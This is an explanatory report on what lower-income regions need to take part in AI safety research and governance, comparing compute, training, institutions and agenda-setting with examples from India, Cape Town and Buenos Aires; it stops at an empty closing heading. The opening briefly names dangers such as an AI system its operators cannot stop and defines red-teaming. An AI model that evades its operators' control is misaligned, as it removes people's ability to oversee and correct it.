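# What a region needs to take part in AI safety research and governance: computing power, data, institutions and trained people

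## What taking part in AI safety work involves, and who does it now

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at making artificial intelligence systems reliable, keeping them under human control and preventing them from causing serious harm. It covers both faults in systems already in use and dangers that may come with much more capable ones, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system that its operators cannot stop. Definitions of the field's scope differ. In *A new writing series*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Okolo (2025) includes both algorithmic bias and existential threats among the field's traditional concerns. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written under a mandate from governments, covers only risks that arise with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It leaves out bias and privacy,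 which the first edition covered.

Most of the people and institutions doing AI safety work are in a handful of countries. The lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania, often called the Global South (Okolo writes "Global Majority"), do little of it, as do many smaller rich states. What a region would need to take part depends on the kind of work.

### The kinds of work and their daily needs

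Alignment researchers look for ways to train AI models to pursue the aims people intend. Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside a model to find out how it arrives at its outputs. The two fields account for almost half of the safety papers at three of the largest machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) classifies every paper accepted at those conferences since 2019 and lists 2,328 on safety, including 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. Researchers in both fields need compute (processing power, usually from specialised chips called GPUs) and colleagues who can catch their mistakes. They often also need white-box access, meaning a model whose internal parameters they can read and change.

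An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model produce harmful output. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised what public testing bodies agree on. The evaluator first states the purpose of the test, then decides whether to draw out the model's best performance or imitate ordinary use, sets the model up accordingly, checks transcripts for faults in the run, and reports the results with their uncertainty. Evaluators therefore need engineers, money for test runs, people who know the subject and the language under test, and access to the model. Often they have only API access, which means they use the model over the internet on the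 provider's terms and see only its inputs and outputs.

Even the established institutes ration time, compute, access and expertise. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) relays published advice from INESIA, France's evaluation institute, for evaluators who are short of any of these. INESIA advises them to work out which decision the result could change, run a light test, and test further only if the light test finds something. A newcomer could follow that advice too.

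Policy researchers study which laws, standards and public bodies would reduce the risks. They need hardly any compute, but they do need paid time, a working knowledge of local law and administration, enough technical understanding to read an evaluation report, and officials who will listen to them.

In intergovernmental negotiation, officials agree on declarations, shared standards and joint bodies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers a recent example, the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Negotiators need a mandate from their government, a travel budget and technical advisers, and they need to still be in the job at the next meeting.

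### Four degrees of taking part

"Participation" can mean a seat in the audience or a hand on the budget. It helps to separate four degrees.

1. *Attending.* People from the region are present at a meeting, sit on an advisory panel or comment on a draft that others wrote.
2. *Contributing data or tasks.* They supply translations, test questions, human ratings or local examples to a project that someone else designed and runs.
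3. *Running the work.* They choose the method, operate the models, score the results and publish under their own names.
4. *Setting the agenda.* They decide which risks deserve study, what a test should measure and where the next money goes.

The *International AI Safety Report* shows how widely these can differ within one project. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, among them Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and the Philippines. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. None of the 33 writers whom Bengio and colleagues list below the chair gives an affiliation with an institution in Africa or Latin America. Two Latin American universities appear among the senior advisers' affiliations, and affiliation does not necessarily indicate nationality. For most of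 the nominating governments in the Global South, then, participation was of the first degree, with a channel for comments.

A region need not move through the degrees of participation in order. In May 2026 Singapore, a city-state of some six million people, convened the meeting that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which lists the technical problems its contributors think most urgent. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Three of the fourteen steering committee members worked at institutions in Singapore, and the other eleven at institutions in Canada, China and the United States. Hosting gave Singapore some influence over the agenda but not control of it, as the three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. The case also shows that few countries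 hold the fourth degree, even in an exercise described as global.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments asked for the evidence review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. A second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science. According to Australia's Department of Industry, the later network of institutes builds on that statement.

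That network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, was founded in November 2024. An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI. The network has ten members: the United States and Canada in North America; the United Kingdom, France and the European Union in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; and Kenya. Kenya is the only African member and the only one from the Global South. No Latin American country is a member, nor are China and India, although India launched its own institute in January 2025. Members exchange methods and have run joint tests of AI models.

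In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a refocus on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States had already removed "safety" from its institute's name in mid-2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The new name describes a network focused on measurement, and a prospective member without a testing team has less to contribute to such a network than to one with a general interest in safety.

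The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and completed its first guidance document on good practice, written for independent evaluators. AISI named the same ten members in its account of the meeting. Nobody appears to have announced a change since.

Attendance at the AI summits has widened, while the body in which governments work out how to test models still has its original membership. Okolo reported criticism of how organisers selected participants for the summits from Bletchley to Paris (February 2025) and of how few poorer countries took part. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, see growing international engagement at Paris and at the 2026 Delhi summit.

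### Where the research comes from

The latest count by country comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *AI safety* page covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The table combines the page's two rankings, one for all safety articles and one for the most-cited 10% from each year.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 (share of world total) | Articles in the most-cited tenth (share) |
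|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 (21%) | 1,643 (30%) |
| China | 6,772 (12%) | 916 (16%) |
| Germany | 2,588 (5%) | 264 (5%) |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 (4%) | 313 (6%) |
| India | 2,327 (4%) | 100 (2%) |
| Canada | 1,486 (3%) | 209 (4%) |
| Australia | 1,186 (2%) | 230 (4%) |
| France | 1,159 (2%) | outside the top ten |
| Italy | 1,047 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| Japan | 931 (2%) | outside the top ten |
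| Singapore | outside the top ten | 165 (3%) |
| South Korea | outside the top ten | 99 (2%) |

No African or Latin American country reaches either top ten. India is the only Global South country besides China that does, and its output grew by 1,481% over the period, far faster than that of any other country in the ranking. But only about 4% of Indian safety articles are in the most-cited tenth, compared with 14% of American ones. This gap is not explained by the Indian papers being newer, because ETO compares each article with others from the same year. By contrast, Singapore published no more than Japan's 931 articles, but 165 of its articles, or at least 17%, are in the most-cited tenth.

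To produce these figures, ETO's colleagues at the Georgetown centre first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote keyword rules and similar tests that roughly reproduced the labels, and a classifier trained on the results sorted the whole collection. ETO's *How we define AI safety* deliberately uses a broad definition, covering research on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This can include a paper on how a vision system handles noisy images, but it excludes most public-policy research, so the count largely misses the safety work that a region without much compute could most easily do.

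ETO's *Documentation* explains that articles are assigned to countries by the institutions their authors list, so a Nigerian researcher at Stanford counts for the United States. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each, so adding up the countries' shares would count some articles more than once. The counts omit articles without an English title or abstract, including some Chinese work and presumably some in Spanish, Portuguese and French. Some articles also lack any record of the authors' institutions.

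The percentages are less reliable than the ranking, and the figures also can't be safely compared with earlier editions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* attributed 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or some 13,500, to American authors. The newer collection is larger but attributes fewer articles to them. A real collapse in American output is implausible, since the same page reports that it grew by 66%. A more likely cause is the change in author-affiliation data that ETO mentions in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

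There appears to be no count by country of safety papers from 2025 or 2026, or of safety researchers for any year. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, instead tracked ten conferences by year and venue. Using a narrower definition of safety centred on highly capable systems, they found that its share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts papers by organisation, with 48 led by MATS, a research fellowship programme, 46 by the Montréal institute Mila and 42 by Google DeepMind. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved, only 150 had a link to any of the specialist safety organisations or funders on a prepared list. Even allowing for missed links, most authors now come from outside these organisations and funders. That is encouraging for a newcomer, though the data don't show whether these authors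 still work mainly at American and Chinese universities, as they may.

A broader definition of safety would not by itself spread the work across more countries. Research on bias in AI is closer to the harms that Okolo wants the field to take up, but it is also geographically concentrated. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 337 papers with first authors in the United States, more than in any other country, and finds that collaboration is mostly among a few Western nations.

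### What must come first

People who want to change this distribution disagree about where a region should start. Some would start with computing capacity, because researchers who rent or borrow every GPU can study only what the owner's price and terms allow. Others would train people first, arguing that hardware and test data are useless without someone who knows how to use them. A third group would start with public institutions, arguing that only a standing body with a budget and a legal mandate can keep staff, negotiate access with developers and join the international network. A fourth group, close to Okolo's position, would first settle which risks count, because a region that takes part before then will devote its computing power, people and institutions to priorities that others chose.

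## The case for building computing capacity first

The political argument for building computing capacity first is that a government enforces its law most easily inside its own borders, and data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, describe how a host state could refuse to let a developer start a training run in a local data centre until auditors had certified the algorithm and the data. A state without data centres has to regulate services that run abroad, where another government may contest its orders.

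The practical half of the case concerns researchers' daily work. Many African researchers have to rent GPUs abroad, often at prices in dollars. Goldstuck (2026), in *SA gets a 400-GPU AI cloud*, lists currency and data-transfer costs among the drawbacks. One South African provider advertises that it charges in rand, according to iAfrica's *Oxide Cloud Services Adds Private AI Pod*. Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs*, write that African researchers who rely on donated cloud credits rarely get newer chips, have to wait until users elsewhere have stopped working, and run out of credits within months. They add that a developer in a G7 country can adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African counterpart may wait up to six days. Gill and Dhar, in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*,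 make a similar comparison between an engineer in London and one in Lagos. Neither article explains where its waiting times come from, so they are better read as illustrations than as measurements.

For safety work, the most direct argument for building computing capacity first is that testing a model requires a machine to run it on. Researchers with API access can test a model on the provider's hardware, but work that needs white-box access usually requires a GPU that the researcher owns, rents or borrows.

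### Counting cloud regions

The best-known account of where AI hardware is located is a census that Lehdonvirta and his colleagues took in October 2023. It covered three large American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three large Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Each company groups its data centres by geographic area into "cloud regions", and customers choose a region when they rent computing power. The researchers used the companies' websites and customer menus to list every region and record which Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They looked for the H100 (2023), the A100 (2020), the V100 (2017) and two variants made for the Chinese market, but found neither variant in any region.

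Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. GPUs were available in 101 of them, spread over 30 countries, and almost half of those 101 were in China (27) and the United States (22). They then sorted the world's countries into three classes.

| Class | Best chips in the country's cloud regions | Members in October 2023 | What the state could police through cloud compute |
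|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suitable for training large models | 17, including the United States, China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom | Training and deployment |
| Compute South | V100, adequate for running finished models | 13, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa | Mainly deployment |
| Compute Desert | None | All other countries | Neither |

The census records which chips a region offers but not how many, because the companies keep the quantities secret. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud firms, companies' private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland, for example, falls in the Compute Desert because its one cloud region had no GPUs, yet it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. In October 2026, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's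 AI computing gap* that Finland had offered to help researchers in South Africa, which is in the Compute South, use LUMI.

Interviews with ten experts helped to explain the concentration. The first large groups of AI developers were in the United States, so cloud companies put their most powerful machines there, and developers elsewhere could usually send their training jobs to those machines without much loss of performance. This also weakens the legal argument for hosting compute, because a country with one or two suitable cloud regions cannot demand much before developers move their training runs elsewhere. The host country has somewhat more leverage over deployment, since users of a voice assistant, for example, notice the delay when the server is far away.

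A later count used the same method but added three European companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that it found 225 cloud regions, and that the 132 with AI chips were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of these countries had hardware for training, and the other nine had hardware only for running finished models. South Africa was the only African country of the 33, and Brazil the only South American one.

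In 2023 the census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Either the companies have withdrawn those old chips or the newer count no longer treats them as AI hardware. If only the definition changed, South America has lost little computing capacity. Some of the rise from 17 to 24 countries with training hardware may also come from counting a wider range of companies.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has adopted the method for its own statistics. In *The geography of AI compute*, it warns against treating the results as a score, since some countries may sensibly choose to use machines abroad.

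### Territory, owner and chip

Having a data centre on one's soil is only one meaning of control. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the paper behind the later count, separates three levels:

1. *Territory:* how much AI compute stands in the country.
2. *Owner:* the nationality of the companies that own the data centres.
3. *Chip-maker:* the nationality of the companies whose chips do the computing.

A country can host data centres without owning them or making their chips. South Africa hosts cloud regions, but every company in the count is American, Chinese or European. If sovereignty requires domestically owned data centres at home, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify, according to ITPro's report on the paper. Even fewer would qualify if sovereignty also covered chips, because most come from Nvidia, an American company whose chips are mostly made in Taiwan.

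Ownership matters because a company also answers to its home government. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US law enforcement demand data that an American company holds, wherever the data centre is. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. This is a first estimate from public data, and it includes some projects that will never train a model. Still, it suggests that a country that invites a foreign cloud company to build locally gets lower latency and some legal authority over the data centre, but shares that authority with the US or Chinese government.

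A supplier's government can also control who gets its chips. According to the 2023 census, American export rules kept the H100 out of Chinese public clouds. A poorer country has no reason to expect the same treatment today, but it could do very little if such restrictions were imposed.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

Advocates of more computing capacity in Africa often say that only 5% of the continent's AI talent has the computing power it needs. The figure comes from Tsado and Lee's article, published on the United Nations Development Programme's website in November 2024. The World Economic Forum (2025) repeats it as the share of "AI innovators" with reliable access to advanced compute, but doesn't say how it was measured.

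Tsado and Lee analysed usage data on 11,000 data scientists belonging to Zindi, an African network that Lee founded. About 1% had GPUs on their own premises. Another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, though most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month, enough for about two hours a day on an ageing A100. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service that limits use.

The 5% are people who own or pay for a GPU, and many of them have less computing power than they want. The lack of a GPU has not necessarily stalled the work of the other 95%, because a network of 11,000 probably includes many learners and analysts whose projects run well enough on a laptop. The figure also has no comparison group, such as European data scientists, so nobody can tell how much of the shortage is specific to Africa and how much is normal for the profession. Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai,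 which promotes local GPU clusters. These caveats do not disprove the shortage, but the figure describes only the members of one network in or before 2024 and cannot show how many African safety researchers lack a GPU.

The World Economic Forum puts Africa's unmet demand for model training at 7 million GPU-hours over three years (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). About 270 GPUs running continuously would meet that demand, and a single commercial site in Cape Town now has over 2,000. Either the estimate is far too low, or access and price are bigger obstacles than the number of GPUs.

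Price matters. *Bridging the new digital divide*, a report from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of yearly economic output per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenya's output per person is around $2,000, so the GPU must be a desktop card, and data-centre chips cost many times more.

### A university cluster in Cape Town

The African Compute Initiative is the clearest attempt to build capacity for researchers rather than for companies. The University of Cape Town announced it in March 2026 as part of AI for Development, a £58 million programme of the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* page lists funding of CAD 8.4 million over 36 months for cloud access and local machines.

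The University of Cape Town promises a working cluster within twelve months, by about March 2027 (*UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026). It expects around 100 active users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third. The grant comes to roughly CAD 28,000 for each of those 300 users, and it also has to cover staff, training and a research programme on who gets access. The university already runs ilifu, a research cloud that has served more than 1,000 astronomers and biologists since 2015, and the new cluster will use the same software. That experience makes the schedule more believable than a first-time builder's would be.

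By June the project was still at the design stage. *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure in Africa* (Thwani, 2026) describes a two-day meeting in May where researchers, funders and engineers discussed storage, user support, maintenance and access rules. Rob Simmonds, who helps run ilifu, told them that a cluster loses most of its value in its first 18 months, so a reliable system that starts early is worth more than the fastest one. The architecture and access rules still needed work after the meeting, and there appears to be no later progress report. Neither of the university's accounts gives the number of GPUs.

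Participants said that a shortage of compute was holding back research on African languages, health, climate and weather forecasting. They did not list AI safety. Safety researchers could presumably still apply, but they would be competing with projects closer to what the funders had in mind.

### India's subsidised pool

India has taken a different approach, on a far larger scale. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, private companies offer GPUs through a government portal and the state pays part of the user's bill. The government initially aimed for 10,000 GPUs and companies offered 14,517, at an average tender price of 115 rupees per GPU-hour (about $1.30 at the time), according to an answer to India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025). The state would cover up to 40%, so users would pay as little as 69 rupees. That is close to the 65 rupees that Business Standard (2026) reported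 in July 2026, when it put the pool at more than 38,000 GPUs. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* gives a figure of more than 45,000 for June, so the reported size varies by source.

Start-ups, small firms, universities, researchers, students and public agencies may apply, but the conditions are narrower in practice. Start-ups, for instance, need official recognition and a record in AI. In February 2026, *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bengaluru, counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use out of about 40,000, or 38%. It suggests that bureaucratic hurdles may be delaying access. The ministry was nonetheless looking to add 25,000 more GPUs.

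Later official figures are hard to reconcile. ANI (2026), in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, reported in August that 237 projects had been approved for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, which a pool of 38,000 GPUs could deliver in about ten days. Yet the IndiaAI portal's page *Number of Our Users* shows allocated subsidies of 13.3 billion rupees. At the average tender price, even the full cost of 9.3 million hours would be only about 1.1 billion rupees. Most of the subsidy must therefore have gone to something not included in the count of hours, probably the companies building large Indian-language models.

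There appears to be no figure for the share of India's GPU pool that goes to safety research. An executive at the Indian Institute of Science told Business Standard that safety researchers should have a baseline allocation, which suggests they don't have one now. The pool shows that a government can make GPUs cheap, but it provides no evidence yet that cheap GPUs lead to safety research.

The Indian prices also affect the choice between buying and renting. Tsado and Lee argue that $1 million spent on credits would give ten start-ups five GPU-hours a day each for two years, while the same money spent on local machines would give fifteen start-ups ten hours a day each for at least five years. In total, that is about 36,500 GPU-hours from renting and 274,000 from buying. Their figures imply a rental price of around $33 an hour. At India's average tender price, $1 million would rent some 750,000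 hours, nearly three times what the local machines would provide. The Indian average covers several kinds of chip, and no single African university could negotiate that price. Even so, a group of governments that negotiated rental in bulk might do better than one that bought hardware.

### LatamGPT

The best-known project in Latin America is LatamGPT, a language model for the region that Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence coordinates with partners in other countries. The University of Tarapacá, in the far north of Chile, hosts its computing. Neither cloud count would include a university machine like this, however large. The project is mainly meant to build a model, and it would serve safety researchers only if its hosts also gave outsiders time on the machine and access to the model's internals.

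### Idle machines

Martin Tisné, who leads the philanthropic AI Collaborative, worries that countries will pay for data centres that then stand unused. The Indian figures give him some support, and so does the mission's spending. Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Misses Fellowship Targets and Faces Budget Cuts, Reveals Parliamentary Panel* reported that the mission had used only 32% of its 2025–26 funds three-quarters of the way through the financial year, and that the finance ministry then granted half of what the technology ministry requested for the next year. In October 2026, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* reported that the companies in the pool would probably turn to foreign customers. Weak demand at home could explain that, but so could higher prices abroad.

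India's design, however, limits the government's losses when GPUs sit idle. Private companies own the machines and the government subsidizes the users, so most of the loss falls on the companies. A government that buys its own cluster bears the loss itself.

Commercial experience in Africa suggests the opposite. Bannier, in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, quotes an executive of the Cassava group, a pan-African technology company, who said that its "AI factories" had reached capacity sooner than expected. The one in Cape Town has more than 2,000 GPUs. Cassava has an incentive to report strong demand, and it has still not set a date for its next site, in Johannesburg. But if the claim is roughly right, African customers will use local GPUs when they can afford them. Those customers may be banks and telephone companies, however, and heavy commercial use does not make a site more useful to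 university researchers.

### The cost to the public purse

David Grigorian objects on fiscal grounds in the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. He argues that public debt is already high in much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full budgetary cost of AI industrial policy poorly. He recommends that they improve governance and create conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

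Poor countries may also have to pay higher interest to borrow, because they compete with large technology companies for the same investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised $194 billion in bonds in the first half of 2026, compared with about $108 billion in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom*. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises developing economies to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them, and only later work towards frontier development. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said of these economies that "they do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, as Cameroon Concord News' *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* reports.

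This is a strong objection to a national programme on the scale of India's, which budgets 45.6 billion rupees for compute alone. It is much weaker against a university cluster for which foreign donors pay CAD 8.4 million. Grigorian and the Bank are also addressing how a poor country can gain economically from AI, rather than what safety research requires. A clinic can use a diagnostic tool without seeing inside it, but someone checking whether the tool is safe may need to examine its internals. Even then, they would need only a modest number of GPUs rather than a whole industry.

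### Local machines with foreign owners

A government may buy computers and put them to full use, yet still not control them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys the "sovereign" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments. It finds that these packages can increase domestic control, but often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign firms without ending it. In India, for example, Financial Express reports that the Bengaluru company ZenteiQ trained two of the three latest national models on Google's cloud, using Google's chips.

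How much this matters depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to stop a dangerous training run needs an operator that will obey, so divided jurisdiction is a serious problem. A researcher who wants to study a downloadable model mostly needs a machine that is available and affordable next month, which a foreign owner can provide. For research, then, the control that matters is often a contract with guaranteed hours, which none of the three levels of sovereignty measures.

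### Sharing machines across borders

Countries that cannot afford enough hardware alone might share it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, and Vilas Dhar, who heads a charitable foundation, take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. CERN's computing grid links 170 centres in 42 countries and gives more than 12,000 scientists access to the laboratory's data. Gill and Dhar credit the grid's success to long investment in common protocols, login systems and agreements about who may do what. They want similar standards for AI, so that a researcher in Accra could use a GPU in Hyderabad.

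The technical side of this looks manageable, and plans for the Cape Town cluster already include a small version. Users will log in with their home university's credentials, and those with poor connections will be able to submit a job and collect the result when their connection returns. The political side is harder because AI researchers, unlike physicists on the grid, do not share one source of data and broadly the same goals. The owner of a GPU can also always rent it to a company instead. Data protection law and export rules may also hinder jobs that cross borders.

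*Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, proposes that smaller states pool just enough compute to have a fallback if a foreign supplier cut them off. This would make their rules more credible without the cost of full independence. For safety work, the fallback might be a few dozen GPUs on which researchers from several countries could always examine open models.

Someone would still have to decide who uses the shared pool first. At the Cape Town workshop, the statistician Georgina Rakotonirainy listed four meanings of a fair queue: shares in proportion, equal waiting times, equal access for each institution, and priority for under-represented groups. She pointed out that these can conflict. A region that owns part of the pool helps choose between them, but if it relies on borrowed time on LUMI or donated credits, it has to accept the provider's choice.

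## The case for training people first

The case for training researchers first is that skilled people can usually find computing power and funding, but computers sit idle without skilled users. Supporters can cite India's underused GPU pool, though slow approvals may be partly to blame. Hardware also loses its value faster than knowledge does. In a 2025 Brookings panel discussion, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worried that national data centres could become "zombie infrastructure". Chips improve so fast that a site may be outdated by the time it is built.

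Several training programmes pay for computing. SPAR, a remote programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, lets each project apply for up to $30,000 for compute and API access, according to *Apps now open for Spring 2026*. The sums needed can be much smaller. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a Manifund appeal for a research fellowship in Cape Town, puts the full cost of a fellow at about $20,500, of which compute is expected to take 2%, or about $400.

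Training people can also produce research sooner than building computing capacity. A newcomer who joins an established laboratory or fellowship gets a supervisor, a research question and access to models, and may have a paper within months. By contrast, the University of Cape Town has allowed a year just to get its new computing cluster running.

But a fellowship's computing budget ends with the fellowship. Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at the ILINA Program in Kenya, told the Brookings panel that African safety work is short of GPUs, cloud access, electricity, internet access and funding. Her programme trains people, so her list suggests that training does not end these shortages.

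### What American researchers said they lacked

The main evidence that trained people matter more than computing power is a survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while working at American institutions. They added a second list of 3,894 AI workers from industry. In the spring and summer of 2022 they received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. If they wrote to everyone on both lists, fewer than 2% replied. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities.

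The researchers first asked about the project that had contributed most to the respondent's field in the previous five years. Of those who answered, 90% rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. The researchers then asked what respondents would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Of the respondents, 52% would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

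The budget question is more useful here than the ratings, because people can rate something as essential even when they have plenty of it. The answers about changed plans support the same conclusion. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project because they had too little compute.

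However, 76% of the survey's respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they didn't have enough compute. Those who used the most compute also worried most about having enough in future, and academics among them worried more than any other group. Someone who studies the internals of large open models is probably more like these heavy users than the average respondent.

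When Gelles and colleagues asked which government resources would be useful, 325 people chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Grants may have come first because they can pay for people or machines. One respondent wanted taxes to fund "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware".

These results transfer poorly to Nairobi or Buenos Aires. The respondents worked in the United States, and 82% of the academics among them used computers on their own institution's premises. In the Zindi data behind the 5% figure for Africa, only about 1% of data scientists had a GPU on site. A team without machines might not spend its next dollar on people, as a team that already has machines naturally would. The survey also closed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and much of today's safety research concerns the large language models that became widespread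 afterwards.

The choice of respondents matters too. *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (AIhub, 2024), written by two of the researchers behind the survey, explains that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that didn't need much, so they reported less concern than policymakers expected. Researchers who couldn't publish at all for lack of compute would mostly be missing from the list of authors. Both problems make compute look less important than it may be for someone starting out.

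The same explanation is also somewhat encouraging, because if thousands of American academics built careers on affordable questions, a region with few GPUs could train people to do the same. The region would then choose its safety topics partly by cost. The interview also supports a more modest claim, which probably holds anywhere, that a large government computer with little technical support is not enough.

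### From a first course to a first job in Buenos Aires

A training route is the sequence of courses, mentored projects and fellowships that leads a newcomer to paid safety work. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024, runs nearly the whole sequence in one city. Its donation appeal on Manifund, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, describes it as the largest such hub in Latin America, with over 250 people in its WhatsApp group and 16 volunteers. The figures for its results are self-reported.

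Newcomers to BAISH start with a 13-week introductory course. They spend two to three hours a week on the material at home, discuss it for two and a half hours on Friday afternoons, and finish with a small project under a mentor. To earn a certificate, they must attend seven of nine sessions and complete the project. The hub has run twelve courses of this general kind and a research workshop, with a little over 80 participants in all.

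The next step is replication. At a weekly workshop, participants discuss a recent safety paper and then program its method themselves. BAISH asks them for at least five hours a week, including preparation. Replication suits beginners because they know from the published result roughly what a working program should produce, so they can find their own mistakes before they attempt unanswered questions.

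They can then try short research projects, often at hackathons run by Apart Research, an organisation that helps newcomers produce safety research. BAISH lists several results, including a first-place award in June 2025 to its co-founder Luca De Leo and five colleagues for a study of a proposed moratorium on superintelligent AI. They identified four ways around the ban and suggested ten amendments.

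The longest step is AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), a six-month scholarship for work on interpretability, evaluations or the oversight of AI systems. According to BAISH's *Our Programs*, scholars work in person for 20 hours a week and receive $600 a month and a computing budget. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for the program to pair master's students and recent graduates of the University of Buenos Aires with established researchers there. With the stipend, students who need a part-time job can give it up or at least work fewer hours.

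AISAR took six scholars in the second half of 2025 and planned to take 15 in its next round. It also reaches people who never apply. In October 2025, for example, it invited the university's computing department to a seminar on AI systems with mathematically specified safety guarantees.

The route should then lead to a publication. BAISH lists Joaquín Machulsky's master's thesis on AI debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides which is right. Machulsky used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits that an ordinary laptop can handle. Another listed work, from October 2025, measures how well a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Eitan Sprejer, the hub's other co-founder, and Iván Arcuschin, who helped set up AISAR, co-wrote it.

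The list is weaker evidence for the training route than it looks. One of the two co-founders is an author of six of its seven works, and all seven date from November 2025 or earlier, before the first scholarships had ended. The list shows that people in Buenos Aires can do safety research with modest resources, but judging whether the courses turn beginners into researchers will require looking at the papers of the first 21 scholars.

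The last step is paid work. BAISH says it has helped at least five members, including directors, get full-time AI safety jobs and 20 get into outside fellowships and courses.

Two features of the route narrow the intake before anyone assesses talent. BAISH requires good English even for the introductory course, presumably because most of the reading is in English. Participants also spend about 65 unpaid hours on that course, and more on the workshop, before they have any chance of a stipend. The hub itself identifies a different bottleneck, the lack of senior people who can work on it full time, and was asking for $3,000 a month for each such post.

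### Other designs and their prices

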